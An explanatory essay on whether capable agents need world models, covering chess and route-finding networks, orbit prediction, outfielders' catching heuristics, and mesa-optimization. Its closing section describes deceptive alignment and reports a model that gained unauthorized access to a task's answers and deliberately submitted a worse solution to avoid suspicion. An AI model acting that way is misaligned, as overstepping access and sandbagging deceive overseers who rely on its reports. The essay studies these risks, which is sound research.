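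*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer version of the network processes its candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position, the network could checkmate immediately with its queen, but it gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The researchers traced this to too much weight on defence.

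Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this happens often. They worked out which move the original network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which it had the right move partway through and then dropped it. Signs of look-ahead remained, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But the last layers favour safe play, while most of these puzzles call for a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from caution, the network solved 71.7 per cent of them. On an ordinary set of puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved. A network can thus contain both look-ahead and heuristics, and the heuristics may determine the move it plays.

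Another chess network that plays without search seems to depend heavily on familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that it is rated 2750 at standard chess but falls towards amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. General look-ahead should help just as much in Chess960, because the pieces move as before, but it also requires judging the positions reached, and that skill may not transfer.

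### Good directions from a bad map

The strongest contrary evidence comes from networks that perform very well at their task and then fail a closely related one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for journeys across Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection at least 91 per cent of the time.

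Making legal moves in a game is weak evidence that a network has a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random contains no information about the board, but its choice is legal in more than 99 per cent of states because the columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different places, the network should allow a continuation that is legal from only one of those places only after the route that leads there. The researchers also forced random detours on the networks by replacing a share of their turns with other legal ones. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

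| Training routes | Treats the same place alike | Tells different places apart | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions contained streets at impossible angles and streets that crossed above others. Correct directions with errors added at the same rate produced a much better map, so occasional errors don't explain these flaws.

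The first two columns may exaggerate the problem. A network trained only on shortest routes should give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, but the test counts this as a failure to learn the street. The test for recognizing the same place is also strict, because a pair of routes fails if a single continuation doesn't match. The random-walk network scored only 0.50 on this test but handled nearly all the detours. Its map is faulty but good enough for rerouting, while the other networks seem to have learned little that helps when they leave their usual routes.

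Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on synthetic games passed their tests, while one trained on championship games failed them and broke down when opponents made unexpected moves. The greater variety of the synthetic games may explain the difference, but their number could matter too. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists 132,588 games in its championship data and about 23.8 million in its synthetic data.

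### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network reuses its model when it learns something new in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In Othello, they gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) already trained on 20 million games did so no more often than an untrained one, scoring 0.70 against 0.71.

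The researchers then trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of the positions of a sun and its planets. The transformer predicted the next position almost perfectly. They trained it further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Its answers were poor, and a program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of them, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

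Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics. Part of the failure may have a simpler cause. The force depends on a planet's mass, but a list of positions contains very little information about that mass because it has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. This can't explain the whole failure, because the network also did badly on the familiar planets of our solar system.

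In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this imperfectly, which made distances, and hence forces, hard to compute. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation and varied how many past positions the network could see. They measured the probes' accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect reading.

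| Past positions visible | Reading the force | Reading the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network apparently fits an ellipse to the orbit and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done, when it is given a long history of positions. When given only two positions, it calculates something like Newton's force. Fitting an ellipse gave more accurate long-range predictions.

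This changes how to read the earlier result, since a network that lacks the law of gravitation may still have a good predictive model of another kind. Liu and colleagues argue that prediction alone is not enough, and suspect that only a network with the underlying law could handle truly new situations. For instance, an agent that could fire a rocket would need to know how the thrust changes the orbit, and the old ellipse does not contain that information. But their evidence comes from probes, and they did not alter the network's internal representation of the force or the ellipse to see whether its predictions changed to match.

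### Collections of narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method. Suppose a model has to add 87 and 65. One group of neurons might favour answers between 145 and 155, and another might favour answers that end in 2. Only 152 satisfies both. Vafa and colleagues cite similar findings about a network that plays Othello.

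Such a description can be hard to disprove, because a researcher who inspects neurons one at a time will tend to find narrow rules. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) avoids this by first listing several possible explanations, including the correct rule for comparing quantities. It then measures how well each one predicts the models' answers and the effects of interventions, and finds that heuristics fit best.

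A network can have both a bag of heuristics and a represented model. Many narrow rules might together compute which Othello squares are occupied, and later layers could use the result. The interventions on the represented board would still succeed, but the network could compute the board incorrectly in an unusual game that the rules don't cover.

### Language models that plan, and agents that don't

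A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. They found a representation of the rhyming word the model was going to use. Changing this representation altered both that word and the words leading up to it. The Sokoban agent responded similarly when researchers changed its route.

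Few other models seem to do this. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and patching on open models and found information at the line break about the coming text. But the Qwen3 models (up to 32 billion parameters) and the Llama-3 models (up to 70 billion) did not use it there and kept relying on the last word of the previous line. Probes alone would have suggested that all of them plan at the line break.

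Work on language models that act in an environment is at an earlier stage. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined models trained to write plans, and most of these models were nearly optimal on new problems of a familiar kind. Linear probes could identify which actions were valid. That is part of a world model, but a full one would also include what each action leads to. Training on random walks with extra exploration gave the most reliable results, which fits the Manhattan finding.

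Giving an agent an explicit world model does not ensure that it searches. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents could call on a simulator, but the one examined in detail mostly used it to confirm a guess it had already made. When the guess was wrong, the simulator could still produce a plausible scene consistent with it. The paper suggests having agents simulate several guesses and compare them. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) instead proposes training a single language model to simulate and evaluate the results of its plans, without a separate simulator.

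### Which kind of model each network has

The table sorts the main results by the three senses of having a model. Information counts as represented only if it can be read from the network and altering it changes the network's behaviour.

| Network | Recoverable from behaviour | Represented | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, synthetic games | Yes, by the tests of continuations | Yes, the present board | Not found |
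| Sokoban | Not tested | Yes, future moves and pushes | Partly, in the weights that extend paths |
| Chess | Not tested | Yes, future moves in tactical puzzles | Not found |
| Manhattan, random walks | A faulty map | Current place readable, not altered | Not found |
| Orbits | No consistent law of force | Ellipse or force readable, not altered | Not found |

The Manhattan network shows why results can differ between the columns. A probe could read its current intersection 99 per cent of the time, yet its directions implied streets that don't exist. The network represented its location well but represented less accurately where each turn would lead, which planning depends on.

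Only the Sokoban agent comes close to having an explicit world model. Its extension weights predict the effect of a push and help to choose the next one, but they are spread through the same network that stores the plan, and nobody can query them about an arbitrary move. The theorem about general agents doesn't apply to this agent because it has only one kind of goal. It learned part of a model anyway, probably because a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and feedback comes too late to help.

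Failing to find a world model or planning in a network does not show that it is absent, because researchers had to guess what to look for in each of these networks. In the Othello network, the first linear probes failed to recover the board state because they were trained to classify pieces as black or white, rather than as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

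## When a heuristic is enough and when prediction is needed

The Sokoban agent learned part of a world model for a task with one kind of goal, while a fielder can run to most fly balls without a world model. The table compares these cases with others from the experiments, robots and theorems.

| Task | Feedback | Delay | Goals | Disturbance | What worked | Model the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
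| Thermostat in a lightly built house | Continuous | Short | One | Open window | Switching at two temperatures | None |
| Person running to a fly ball | Continuous | About 0.2 s in a flight of 3 s or more | One | Altered flight or gravity | An angle rule or a constantly revised prediction | None required, perhaps a recoverable one |
| Astronaut catching by hand | Continuous, but too late to time the start | About 0.2 s, as long as the movement itself | One | Ball does not accelerate | Starting too early, then correcting by eye | Recoverable expectation of gravity |
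| Simulated fielder, ball overhead | Poor while running away from the ball | Varied | One | Random flight | Planning, with glances back | Explicit, by design |
| Robot arm catching throws | Camera tracking | Flight under 0.9 s | One | Unfamiliar throws | Planner | Explicit, by design |
| Ace at table tennis | 200 ball positions a second | 0.02 s, but a full swing and return takes 0.8 s | Nine types of shot | Spin, human opponents | Policy trained in a simulator | Partly recoverable |
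| Sokoban network | Full view of the board | None | One kind | New levels | Forming a plan before moving | Represented, partly explicit |
| Manhattan directions | Its own earlier turns | None | Many destinations | Forced detours | Training on random walks | Recoverable, but faulty |
| General agent in the theorem | True state at every step | None | Very many | None | Any sufficiently competent policy | Recoverable |

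The last column depends partly on the methods available. Researchers could alter the Sokoban network's activations but not a fielder's, so a fielder might have a represented model that these experiments could not detect. The cases also differ in several ways, so it helps to consider task features one at a time.

### Five conditions for a reactive rule

A control heuristic, or reactive rule, is enough for a task when:

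- the agent can sense a quantity that reliably leads to success if the agent controls it
- the agent can keep sensing it until the task is done
- the delay in responding is short compared with the time available
- the agent can still correct its errors
- the goal stays the same.

Under these conditions, the agent can notice and correct any departure from the right course before it matters. A forecast might still improve its performance, for example by filtering out noise, but the agent can succeed without one. Catching an ordinary fly ball meets all five conditions.

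Pursuers who keep a constant bearing can fail when the target later speeds up. Zhao (2015), in *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, discusses an experiment by Diaz, Phillips and Fajen. Participants used a pedal to control their speed along a straight path and tried to intercept a target that usually sped up after about three seconds. Someone who keeps the bearing constant has no reason to accelerate until the target does, which may be too late. The participants learned to accelerate early, though they still missed about 45 per cent of the time after practice. In a similar experiment by Morice and colleagues, people could intercept the target about 90 per cent of the time, and their speeds fitted the constant-bearing rule.

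A driver changing lanes has to turn the wheel one way to leave the old lane, then the other way to straighten up in the new one. Wallis and colleagues had people do this in a driving simulator, in a tunnel that went completely dark. Drivers who changed lanes easily in the light usually failed to straighten up in the dark, even when they saw the result after each attempt. Without sight of the road, they had to predict how the car's direction would change, and evidently they couldn't do so well enough to steer. A task may therefore require predictions that even an experienced agent can't make.

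Delay matters more when people intercept a target with their hands than when they travel to it. *Characterisation of visual guidance of steering to intercept targets following curving trajectories* (2022) describes it as widely accepted that people moving to intercept a target normally rely on current information. *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception* (2026), which is mainly about hand movements, instead treats anticipation as essential because of delays in sensing and moving. A major league fastball reaches the plate about 410 milliseconds after release, and the batter starts to swing about 200 milliseconds before contact. If the batter's reaction time is 200 milliseconds, only what they saw before release and in about the first 10 milliseconds of flight can affect the start of the swing.

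The batter may still not need a model of the ball's flight. Rob Gray found that experienced players hit a simulated ball much more accurately when it came at one of two speeds than when its speed varied over a wide range. Zhao suggests that they learned to map the ball's early motion directly to a swing, which is easier with only two speeds. A learned response can replace prediction if the agent has met the situation often enough.

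When an agent can't undo its mistakes, as in Sokoban, choosing the best immediate action may be a bad strategy. Rothkopf and Hayhoe describe a milder example, in which people searched an irregular shape for a hidden target and could move their eyes only once or twice. Suppose the shape has five parts in a row, with chances of 15, 20, 30, 20 and 15 per cent of containing the target, and each look covers three neighbouring parts. Looking at the middle first covers 70 per cent, but a second look adds only 15. Looking at the left three parts first covers 65 per cent, and a second look covers all the rest. When people had two looks, they accepted a first look that was less useful on its own, as a planner would.

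The last condition is a fixed goal. A fielder who must choose between chasing the ball and covering a base needs to know whether the ball is catchable before committing to the run. Postma and colleagues point out that optical acceleration cancellation does not cover this judgment.

### Zhao and Warren on doing without a model

Zhao's thesis expands an argument that Zhao published in 2015 with William Warren, who worked on the 2009 virtual-reality experiment. Zhao and Warren distinguish model-based control from on-line control, which uses current sensory information. One way to test which kind people use is to remove that information, because a good model should keep working for a while without it.

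People can look at a target on the ground, close their eyes and walk to it about as accurately as with their eyes open, if it is no more than nine metres away. At 12 metres or more, the distances they walk vary much more. People catch less well when they see the ball only in 20-millisecond glimpses separated by 80-millisecond gaps.

Zhao also had people walk to intercept a target that changed speed after 2.5 seconds. The change was the same on every trial in a block, and people learned to turn more beforehand when the target was about to speed up. But when the target vanished at the moment its speed changed, they turned through roughly the same angle afterward, whatever the change was. Zhao concludes that people normally use on-line control and, when they can't see, fall back on spatial memory, rough heuristics and learned mappings.

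This is good evidence against a detailed simulation of the target, which is what Zhao means by an internal model. It does not rule out a recoverable model, since an observer could tell from the early turns whether the target would speed up.

Zhao also argues that nobody could test for a model that decays almost immediately, and that such a model would add nothing to on-line control. Later work answers both points. In simulations by Höfer and colleagues, predictors that continuously updated their estimates performed better than angle rules when vision was noisy. *The predictive outfielder* used altered gravity to distinguish a continuously revised prediction from one version of the angle rule, even while people could see the ball.

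Another reply comes from *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* (2019), which objects that on-line models cover steering only once the driver has the relevant visual information. A driver could steer by what is in view while moving their eyes to where they expect to need information next.

People may also switch between the two kinds of control. *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception* (Treviño, Martín and colleagues, 2026) found that people shifted between prediction and reaction within a single attempt to intercept a target with a cursor, depending on the target's speed. Hiding the target made their movements less predictive, while hiding their own cursor had little effect. This suggests that they could track their own movements better than an outside object's.

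### Prediction for the target, feedback for the steering

Many of these findings fit a mixed design, in which prediction sets a target and feedback steers towards it. A heating system could use a weather forecast to choose a temperature for each hour and a thermostat to maintain it. The forecast needn't account for every draught, because the thermostat will correct small errors.

The fielder in *The predictive outfielder* also combines prediction and feedback, with a simple controller that follows a constantly updated estimate of the landing place. Diaz and colleagues' model of the pedal task keeps the constant-bearing rule but applies it to a forecast, so the simulated person adjusts speed to cancel the change in bearing expected between 0.5 and 3.5 seconds ahead.

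*Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* (2024) reports evidence that fish separately forecast their own motion and their prey's. A fish sees how the prey moves relative to itself, so it has to allow for its own movement. If the prey seems to drift left at five centimetres a second while the fish moves right at three, the prey is actually moving left at two. A forecast based on the apparent motion alone would be wrong as soon as the fish changed speed.

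In a design that combines prediction with feedback, the prediction only has to be accurate enough for feedback to correct the remaining error. Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, had people intercept simulated fly balls that were hidden for the last 750 to 1,250 milliseconds of flight. They suggest that short-term visual memory and implicit knowledge of the environment help people predict the hidden part. By contrast, *Preventing late corrections reveals anticipatory motor control* (2026) describes people in ordinary interceptions as gradually committing to a future meeting point while remaining able to correct their movement. The balance between prediction and feedback can therefore change during a movement.

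### Tasks that seem to require representation

In *Doing without representing*, Clark and Toribio (1994) accepted that close coupling to the environment can explain some behaviour, but argued that other problems are "representation-hungry". Some of these involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as what would happen if a player pushed a certain box. Others require an agent to respond in the same way to things that have little in common physically, such as everything in a house that a burglar might want. Neither kind of problem gives the agent an obvious sensory quantity to control.

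Critics reply that an agent can sometimes deal with an absent thing by responding to something present. The family's heating table, for example, uses only the current temperatures to bring about a future state, a house at 20 degrees by seven in the morning. The agent's past can also shape its response without leaving it a model to consult, as trial and error shaped the table.

This reply works for familiar problems, such as the one goal the installer adjusted the table for. Clark and Toribio's argument is therefore strongest for possibilities the agent has never tried. Even then, a representation need not be a world model. An agent that remembers the ladder is in the shed represents something out of sight, but this memory does not predict what will happen if someone moves the ladder.

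When people walk over rough ground, it is hard to tell whether they are using prediction or a heuristic. Rothkopf and Hayhoe report that walkers choose routes at least five steps ahead and take detours to avoid height changes, and that how far they will detour depends on their leg length. They see this as evidence that walkers have internal models of their own bodies. But the next five steps are usually in view, so a walker might simply have learned to head for ground that looks easy for someone with their legs. An experimenter could test this by changing how hard a step is without changing how it looks, for example by adding weights to the walker's ankles.

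### From fielders to AI agents

The case for applying the lesson of the outfielder to AI runs as follows:

1. Catching fly balls is a skilled behaviour that copes with varied and uncertain conditions.
2. A fielder can do the running by controlling visual angles, without a world model.
3. Skilled behaviour therefore does not always require a world model.
4. The tasks of capable AI agents resemble catching in the relevant ways.
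5. Capable AI agents therefore do not require world models either.

The argument holds as far as step three. Step two requires only that the rule can work, and simulated fielders have caught the ball without a model, so it doesn't matter here whether people also predict.

Step four is the weak one because catching is a single task, and fielders have years to learn what to watch. Evolution had far longer to adapt dragonflies to hunting, and Höfer and colleagues' learned policy came from a search over thousands of simulated flights. A general agent has to act on a new goal without repeating such a search. Wilson and Golonka, who favour replacing internal models with perception and action, write that embodied solutions "solve specific tasks, not general problems".

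Even a small change can make a learned rule useless. Zhao describes an experiment by Owens and Warren in which people walked to intercept a target that always moved round the same circle. After six to ten attempts, some learned to cut across the circle and meet the target on the far side. When the target could follow either of two circles, people abandoned the shortcut and went back to keeping the target at a constant bearing.

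Whether the conclusion in step five is true also depends on what "world model" means. If it means a recoverable model, Richens and colleagues proved the conclusion false for agents as general as their theorem requires. If it means an explicit model, the conclusion could still be true for those agents. For a robot with one job, such as returning a shuttlecock, the conclusion may hold in both senses.

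One argument against the need for explicit models in general agents is that a large stock of heuristics might cover many goals. An agent trained on millions of tasks would rarely meet an entirely new one, and could often handle a new goal by combining familiar skills.

But it would have to choose the right combination. Suppose a household robot has 20 skills, such as opening a door, following a wall and lifting a box, each run by a reactive rule. It could choose five different skills and order them in about 1.9 million ways. If someone asks it to fetch the ladder from the shed without letting the dog out, it has to know that opening the back door would release the dog and that the side gate also leads to the shed. The reactive rules for opening doors and following walls don't contain either fact.

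The agent could also use cues to choose what to do, such as "avoid any door with a dog behind it", and it may learn enough of them from experience to handle common requests. For a new combination of goals, it needs information about what its skills lead to, whether that information is stored in a simulator or spread through the weights of a network. The information can be coarse, since a robot choosing between the door and the gate needs to know where each leads but not how hinges work.

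*What Capable Agents Must Know* similarly argues that good performance across a set of tasks requires only the predictive structure those tasks test. A general agent might therefore have a good model of the results of running to a ball, opening a gate or lifting a box, and still run to the ball by watching an angle.

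## What each answer means for mesa-optimization

A household robot might choose between the back door and the side gate by predicting where each leads, or by following cues it learned in other houses. The difference matters to safety researchers because an agent that can predict outcomes can compare plans, which requires a standard for ranking them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training could produce a system that searches for outputs by its own standard, which might differ from the one its developers used in training. They called it a mesa-optimizer, from a word they give as Greek for "below", because it sits one level below the training process that produced it.

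### Optimizers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or something similar for the candidates that do best on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Training algorithms meet this definition because they search through possible settings of a network's weights for ones that do well on the base objective, such as expected reward. The network they find may or may not be an optimizer too. If it is, the objective it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective.

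A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching. A thermostat fails the definition for the same reason. Each reading leads straight to one action without any comparison of alternatives, although the thermostat could be said to represent an objective, since it contains its two switching temperatures. The heating controller that simulates several hundred boiler schedules is an optimizer, but not a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote its search. A neural network would be a mesa-optimizer if training it to run the boiler led it to compare schedules internally.

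To show how the two objectives can differ, Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward for reaching a door. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things would earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward would not favor either one. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that aims for red things would still navigate well, but it would go to the furniture instead of a door.

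Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The difference between a behavioural objective and a mesa-objective is roughly like the difference between a recoverable model and an explicit one, since an observer can infer a behavioural objective whether or not any part of the system stores it. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that competently pursue a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

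### Why training might favour search

One of their arguments concerns variety. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose an agent faces N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total. Of these, f(x) bits go into building a network that can supply x bits of its own by searching while it runs. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, whereas the network can apply its x bits to whichever situation it is in. The best amount of search is then

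x* = arg max [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With ten situations, the best x is 5, and each situation gets 102.5 bits, compared with 100 without search. With 50 situations, the best x is 25, and each gets 32.5 bits, compared with 20 without search. Search contributes 5 of the 102.5 bits in the first case and 25 of the 32.5 in the second.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs its own policy. Fly balls differ, but Chapman's rule works for nearly all of them, so N is close to one for running to a fly ball. The argument therefore applies only to tasks with no shared rule, and it cannot show which tasks those are.

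Training methods also tend to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short way to describe a complicated policy. For a long maze, a program that finds a path through any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it could produce a general maze solver from a single maze.

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a penalty on running time should favour heuristics worked out in advance. A table that stores a separate answer for every input, like the family's heating table, cannot be a mesa-optimizer.

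### Selection and control

Their definition leaves out systems that steer towards an outcome without searching. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, argued that researchers should study these too. In Demski's terms, a selection process tries out candidates, gets feedback on each and tries again, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets a single run. The main example, a heat-seeking missile, has one flight to reach its target, so every adjustment matters.

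Demski uses several examples to ask when a controller starts to resemble an agent. A bottle cap has no sensors and a thermostat has one. A plant is like a very complex thermostat, since it does complicated things in a complicated environment with no apparent target stored inside it. A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target, but Demski guesses it steers by formulas. If so, it has no goal by Hubinger's definition, even though it predicts where the target will be and works out how to get there. The simulated fielder in the altered-gravity study is the same kind of system. A chess program is a controller because it can't take moves back and so has to play each game well, and it is also a selector because it searches through many possible moves. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before this point.

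One of Hubinger's co-authors commented on Demski's essay that they had focused on search because of an intuition that, on unfamiliar inputs, a selector will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely just to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and thought a distinction based on behaviour alone would be better, since it is "ultimately the behaviour that does the damage", but the group had not found one.

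Demski replied that missile-like controllers, which contain a model and a represented objective but use no search, might be simple enough for training to find. A method meant to eliminate mesa-optimizers by limiting their processing power would probably miss these controllers, because they need very little. The co-author doubted that such controllers could handle complex tasks. A missile that had to identify a good target on its own and evade countermeasures would probably need some kind of search.

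Training can also produce controllers that adapt as they run. Suppose a network trains on thousands of pairs of slot machines, and the better machine varies between pairs. It will learn to try both machines and then stick with the one that pays more, and will keep doing so after its weights stop changing. Some researchers see this as a learning algorithm inside the network, and find it more worrying than a thermostat because it can adjust to new circumstances. Others see only a policy that depends on its observations, like a Pong program that moves its paddle according to the ball's position. Either way, the network can handle a new pair of machines without search, which somewhat weakens the intuition that controllers fail on unfamiliar inputs.

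### Four kinds of system

Whether a system consults a predictive model is a separate question from whether it searches. The table gives an example and a likely failure for each combination.

| | Searches over candidates | Does not search |
|---|---|---|
| **Consults a predictive model** | Controller that simulates hundreds of boiler schedules. It may find an effective plan for the wrong objective. | Missile that steers by formula towards a predicted position. It may reach the wrong target, or miss because its prediction is wrong. |
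| **Has no predictive model** | Program that drafts 50 replies and sends the one its scorer rates highest. It may send replies that exploit the scorer's mistakes. | Fielder who cancels optical acceleration. The fielder may keep controlling the angle when doing so no longer leads to the ball. |

A planner with a model can find solutions that nobody foresaw. Suppose the heating controller can also open and close the vents in each room, but its comfort score depends on a single sensor in the hall. If it simulates enough combinations, it will find that closing every vent except the one in the hall saves fuel. The missile could not find a solution like this, because its formulas give only one response to each situation.

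The program that drafts replies shows that search can do harm without forecasting. Suppose 2 per cent of its drafts are confidently wrong, and its scorer always rates these highest. If it sent its first draft each time, 2 per cent of its replies would be confidently wrong. If it chose from 50 drafts, about 64 per cent would be, because it would send a confidently wrong draft whenever there was at least one among the 50.

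A system with neither a model nor search can still be very good at the wrong task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent like this can jump gaps and dodge enemies well while ignoring a coin that someone has moved.

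Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer does not include a predictive model, so the program that drafts replies is an optimizer and the missile is not. Finding a world model inside a network therefore doesn't show whether the network is a mesa-optimizer. Some networks don't fit clearly into one cell, such as the Sokoban agent, which suppresses one route in favour of another without computing a total score for either.

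### From a model to a mesa-optimizer

It is tempting to reason that capable agents contain world models and must therefore be mesa-optimizers. The full argument has five steps:

1. An agent that can achieve many different goals has a recoverable model of its environment.
2. The agent consults this model when it acts.
3. It uses the model to compare candidate actions or plans.
4. It compares them by an objective represented inside it.
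5. This objective comes from training and may differ from the one its developers intended.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues establishes only step one. Step two does not follow, because the agent that looked up its bets about the door in a table reveals every transition probability without consulting a model. Step three does not follow from step two either, because the missile uses a model without comparing anything. One commenter on Demski's essay takes the good regulator theorem to mean, roughly, that for any task at least one of the best controllers selects, but adds that others may not.

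Steps four and five need the most additional support, because the agents in the theorem receive their goals as inputs. An agent asked to fetch a ladder may represent that goal and search for a way to achieve it, but its objective will change with the next request. Hubinger worries about an objective that training has instilled in the agent and that stays the same across requests. The theorem's standard of competence slightly limits such an objective, because the agent must still succeed at the goals it is given. But those goals have no deadline, so the agent could pursue something else along the way.

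Among the missing steps, two and three become more plausible as the agent becomes more general. A household robot with many skills, for example, cannot have practised every combination of them, so comparing a few combinations in advance would often help. Whether these steps occur in practice depends on which solutions training tends to find.

### Does gradient descent favour inner search?

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that the case for mesa-optimizers relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. Search programs are short, but they can be extremely slow. For instance, bogosort, probably the shortest sorting program, shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which takes more than 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

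A network has a fixed amount of compute and memory for each output. The essay's example allows at most 50 steps in series, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Evaluating a candidate takes some of these resources, which the network could have used for a better policy. On this view, gradient descent is more likely to produce a large collection of heuristics, or something else that people have little intuition about.

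The essay allows for exceptions. In randomly generated mazes there may be no shortcuts to learn, so search would have little disadvantage compared with the alternatives. Evolution may have favoured search in humans because it had to fit the instructions for a brain into a much smaller genome, and future training methods might impose a similar limit. The argument also doesn't cover control, so gradient descent could still produce systems that represent a desired outcome and steer towards it.

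Much of the dispute in the essay's comments was over what "search" means. In the essay, it means evaluating many candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth defines it more broadly, as any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan that solves it. One critic who used the broader definition pointed out that people solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and evaluate few complete solutions. The essay's author replied that this makes human reasoning "not very search-like". Under the broader definition, even solving a set of equations by elimination could count as search, although it involves no candidates.

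Other objections concern what training finds. One commenter expected networks to combine search with learned heuristics that reduce the computation it needs. Another argued that training is more likely to find simple behaviours because more settings of the weights produce them. The author replied that gradient descent seems to favour functions that are small in a certain mathematical sense rather than ones with short descriptions. The author also cited AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II very well and probably does not evaluate many possibilities before acting. Hubinger's co-author had used the same example but thought it possible, though doubtful, that AlphaStar searches internally.

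The budget argument is strong for a network that must answer in one pass, though studies of chess networks have found signs of look-ahead even there. It is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A model that takes 50 steps per token and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100,000 steps, and it can write down several plans and compare them. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the ability to save and revisit intermediate results would make mesa-optimization more likely.

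### Anticipating training and oversight

If capable agents need models that they consult, deceptive alignment, one of Hubinger's most serious concerns, becomes more plausible. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer has the wrong objective but learns enough about the base objective to perform well on it during training, because doing so serves its own objective. If the agent that aims for red things understood that training would change it for ignoring doors, it could head for doors until training ended. To do this, it would have to predict how training responds to its actions, compare the results of obeying and disobeying, and care about something beyond the current maze.

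The theorem concerns the environment in which the agent achieves its goals, so an agent could have a detailed model of doors and ladders without modeling its training process. It has more reason to learn about its training when its reward depends on another program's evaluation, because correctly guessing what that program checks will help it score well.

Some language models already reason about being checked. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Taken at face value, this reasoning shows the model comparing two actions by their predicted consequences. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't correspond neatly to what it then does.

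If heuristics are enough for capability, fewer capable agents will be able to plan deception. An agent that never compares possible futures cannot decide to behave well now so that it can act differently later. Demski similarly suggests that controllers without search could be severely misaligned but would not turn on their developers through an explicit plan. Demski cautions, however, that nobody understands such systems well enough to be sure.

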